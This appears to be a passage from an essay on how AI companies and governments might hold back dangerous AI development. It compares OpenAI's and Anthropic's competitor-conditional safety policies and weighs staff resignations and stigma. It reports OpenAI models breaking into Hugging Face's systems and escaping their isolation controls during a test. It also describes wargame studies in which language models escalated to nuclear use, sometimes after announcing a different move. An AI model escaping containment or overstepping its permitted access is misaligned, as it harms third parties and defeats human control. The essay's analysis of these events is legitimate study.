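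Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10, and several companies at 9 had such a clause. If a company without one released a dangerous model with safeguards of 4, the others could drop to 5. The clause gives none of them a reason to lower its safeguards first, but it could let the least careful company cause the rest to lower theirs. The condition about overall risk is the main protection against this. If OpenAI applied that condition strictly, it could relax its safeguards only where a second dangerous model would add little harm.

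In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was still using the existing version in September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability.

Anthropic changed its policy more openly. In the version in force since July 2026, the company says it used to promise to keep the risks from its own models acceptably low "without regard to" what other developers did. A footnote in the October 2024 version made an exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. The February 2026 rewrite made this dependence on rivals central to the policy.

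Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what other companies do from those it recommends for the whole industry. For example, it will maintain its existing protections against people using its models to make known kinds of biological weapons. But the industry-wide recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

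The policy also includes three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

| What Anthropic has good evidence of | What it commits to |
|---|---|
| **No competitor will soon have such a model** | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| **All competitors with such models have contained the risk** | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good |
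| **A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost** | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these commitments requires Anthropic to delay when a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is when the temptation to go ahead is likely to be greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the commitments don't cover. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are already dangerous, its board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve.

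Good evidence about *all* competitors will also be hard to get. If Anthropic had four competitors and thought each was 90% likely, independently of the others, to have contained the risk, the chance that all four had would be about 66%. That is just below the two thirds the bakers needed.

A conditional rule like this is weaker than an unconditional promise to hold back, but rivals may find it easier to believe. It also gives a careful competitor reason to expect that Anthropic will match its restraint, which is useful if the companies are in the bakers' position and each would rather hold back as long as the others do. It does not help against a competitor that would gain by crossing the limit whatever Anthropic did.

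Both companies have also held back without waiting for rivals. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). Its new monitoring uses about 20% more computing power (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). In November, Anthropic delayed the release of its latest model by six weeks to develop new protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if he was not satisfied by January (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

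These decisions count against the idea that AI companies hold back only when they expect their rivals to, but they are weaker evidence that the companies acted out of conviction. The break-in gave OpenAI new reasons to fear regulators, lawsuits and another incident, all of which lower the payoff from going ahead. Anthropic delayed a release, which may have cost it sales without slowing its research.

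Anthropic also urged the federal government to introduce pauses in training, which would bind its rivals too. A baker who wants to close on Sundays but fears closing alone would have the same reason to ask the town for a law. The company plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

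States have found it easier to agree on limits that require them to give up little. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader was likely to want to hand that decision to AI, so neither had much to gain by breaking the agreement, and the two sides needed little trust in each other to make it. The agreement did not cover how fast either country develops AI, where each government may fear that the other will gain a lead.

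### Conviction among the people who build AI

In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on *red lines* for AI, meaning uses and behaviours that they would never permit. A month later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported building it.

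Neither appeal makes the prohibition depend on what rivals do. The conditions for lifting the ban on superintelligence concern safety and consent, so a larger profit would not be a reason to end it. The signatories therefore describe something close to a moral norm, although signing an appeal requires little more of them than answering a survey.

Giving up a job is better evidence. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton explains why he resigned in August 2026 to join METR. Another Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned shortly afterwards. Benton mainly blames competition, which he says pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high". If he is right, putting more conscientious people in charge would help only if they would act on their convictions even when it meant falling behind.

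In October, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, published an open letter titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). In it, he admits that he played down warnings for years because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, since their work sometimes conflicts with the aim of releasing the next model. He writes that "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable." Taken literally, this is an absolute conviction that would rule out even his own project to build safe AI unless the risk were zero.

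The main objection to leaving is that it hands decisions to people with fewer scruples. Suppose nine people vote on whether to release a model, and five of them would delay a dangerous one however much money was at stake. If two of the five resign and the company replaces them with people who would release it, the vote changes from 5–4 for delay to 6–3 for release. Bengio accepts that there are real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack.

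This objection is strongest for people who can stop something. An employee whose warnings the company regularly overrules gives up less influence by leaving, and may gain some by informing the public or working for an outside evaluator. Resigning is also evidence that the warning is sincere, because the employee gives up a job. The decision is harder for someone who has little influence now but might cast a deciding vote in two years.

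People can also stop acting on a conviction they still hold. Coxon told *Time*, in a passage that Bengio quotes, that many colleagues had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. They still thought the race was dangerous, but they no longer believed that their own restraint would make a difference.

Moral conviction can increase the temptation to race. According to Bengio, each American company claims that only it would deploy the most powerful AI morally. A company that sincerely believed this would see winning as a duty, so it would want to win more than a company seeking only profit would. More conscientious staff would then speed up the race unless they also doubted that their own company was fit to win it.

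Employees have influence partly because companies need them. One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. A company in that position could lose a tenth of its researchers and carry on. Staff who objected would therefore have the least power to slow the work when the temptation might be greatest, unless their objections had already led to rules that no longer depended on them.

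### When AI systems make the decisions

If companies and governments hand decisions to AI systems, it will matter whether the systems hold back when people would. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the political scientist Kenneth Payne studied a related question by having language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google played 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played itself once.

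On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. They then announced an action and chose one, which could differ from what they had announced. Their 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation simulated an accident by replacing a choice with a more aggressive one, and the other side could not tell that it was accidental.

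At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one threatened a strategic nuclear strike. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule twice turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

Deadlines made a large difference to GPT-5.2.

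| GPT-5.2's record | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons** | 17% | 100% |
| **Games won against the other two models** | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Payne suggests that OpenAI's training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation that enough pressure could overcome. Its restraint would then resemble a moral conviction that people abandon when the stakes are high enough. Even under a deadline, GPT-5.2 kept some restraint and tried to limit its strikes to military targets. But a deadline also removes the later turns in which an opponent could retaliate, so a purely strategic player might behave the same way, as in the academics' final house swap. Payne notes that outsiders can't prove the training was responsible.

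The games are also limited evidence about real decisions. Each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so other features of that scenario may have contributed to the change. The models were playing to win, they were sometimes told in their prompts that the opportunity might not come again, and no real lives were at stake. No people played the same games for comparison, although Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

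The simulations still give a reason not to assume that AI systems will share a human taboo just because they were trained on human writing. All three models treated the first use of a nuclear weapon as a serious step, but Claude and Gemini mostly discussed it as a means to an end. A model can learn that people regard an act as forbidden and still weigh the gains.

The Hugging Face break-in raises the same problem outside a simulation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to test their full abilities, and they got past the controls meant to isolate them. A company may therefore be sincerely committed to a limit that its own systems cross.

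AI systems could also show restraint more reliably than people. A president's successor may not share her convictions, whereas a company can copy a model's trained restraint exactly into thousands of running systems. But the company can also train that restraint away. If the gain from doing so grew large enough, the model's restraint would last only as long as the people who controlled its training chose not to remove it.

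### Verification, stigma or both

One approach to limiting AI relies on mutual interest and each side's ability to check what the other does. OpenAI has called for leading companies to act together and for governments to change incentives, help with monitoring and encourage international collaboration. Anthropic likewise says in its policy that the best solution is probably for outside bodies to judge whether each developer has made an adequate case for safety. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes principles for legislation alongside Anthropic's voluntary steps.

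This approach can work among companies and governments that don't share any moral view. But detection alone may not be enough, as with the boat owner whose temptation rose to 9. A harsher penalty could still deter him. If discovery left him with −5 each season instead of 1, the minimum discount factor would fall from 0.75 to 0.43. An agreement on AI would therefore need penalties that could grow with the gains from breaking it, and somebody willing to impose them. Like the Indian villagers who put up with unfair offers once the sums were large, governments might hesitate to punish a company or country they had come to depend on.

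Another approach is to build a stigma, so that people see certain kinds of AI development as wrong and refuse to take part. A stigma could restrain people even when nobody is watching, and an engineer who believed in the limit might report a secret breach that inspectors would miss. The evidence for this comes mostly from the history of nuclear weapons, which has other possible explanations, and from experiments in which many people held back even though it left them worse off. The recent withdrawals from the landmine treaty show that governments can give up a stigmatized weapon and then reclaim the option to use it when they feel threatened.

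A stigma also needs a line that people can recognise. Anyone can tell whether a country has dropped a nuclear bomb, but few people could tell whether AI had doubled the rate of AI progress. Anthropic has revised its own definition of that threshold more than once since February 2026. A ban on releasing models that help people make biological weapons would be easier to explain, though still hard to test. If governments drew a line that only specialists could understand, the public would have little to be outraged about when a company crossed it.

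Bengio wants both enforced rules and moral restraint. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports his call for treaties and guardrails like those for nuclear arms, and his letter appeals to researchers' consciences. The 2025 call for red lines also combined the two, asking governments for enforcement as well as prohibitions. The approaches could support each other. Some people will hold back only if others do, and inspections would reassure them that others were. People with strong convictions would be more willing to report breaches and to punish them even when doing so hurt their own interests.

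They could also undermine each other. A company that could earn billions from a forbidden model might see a modest fine for training it as a fee, as parents in Haifa may have seen the fine for lateness. A penalty that clearly punished wrongdoing, such as losing the right to train large models, would be harder to mistake for a fee.

Bengio also recalls that in 1946 the American representative Bernard Baruch offered the United Nations a plan to place atomic weapons under international control. Within a year the plan had collapsed because, in Bengio's account, neither side would leave the race first. Horror at what the bombs had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki did not give either side enough confidence in the other to do so.

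Another option, suggested by the opponents of the neutron bomb, is to keep the temptation from growing. For AI, this would mean limiting the research that helps a leader pull further ahead, before any company has the lead. At that stage, each company would lose less ground by pausing, and none could yet be confident of winning. But the danger would be harder to demonstrate, so governments would have to act on forecasts, and companies that doubted those forecasts would see only what they were giving up.
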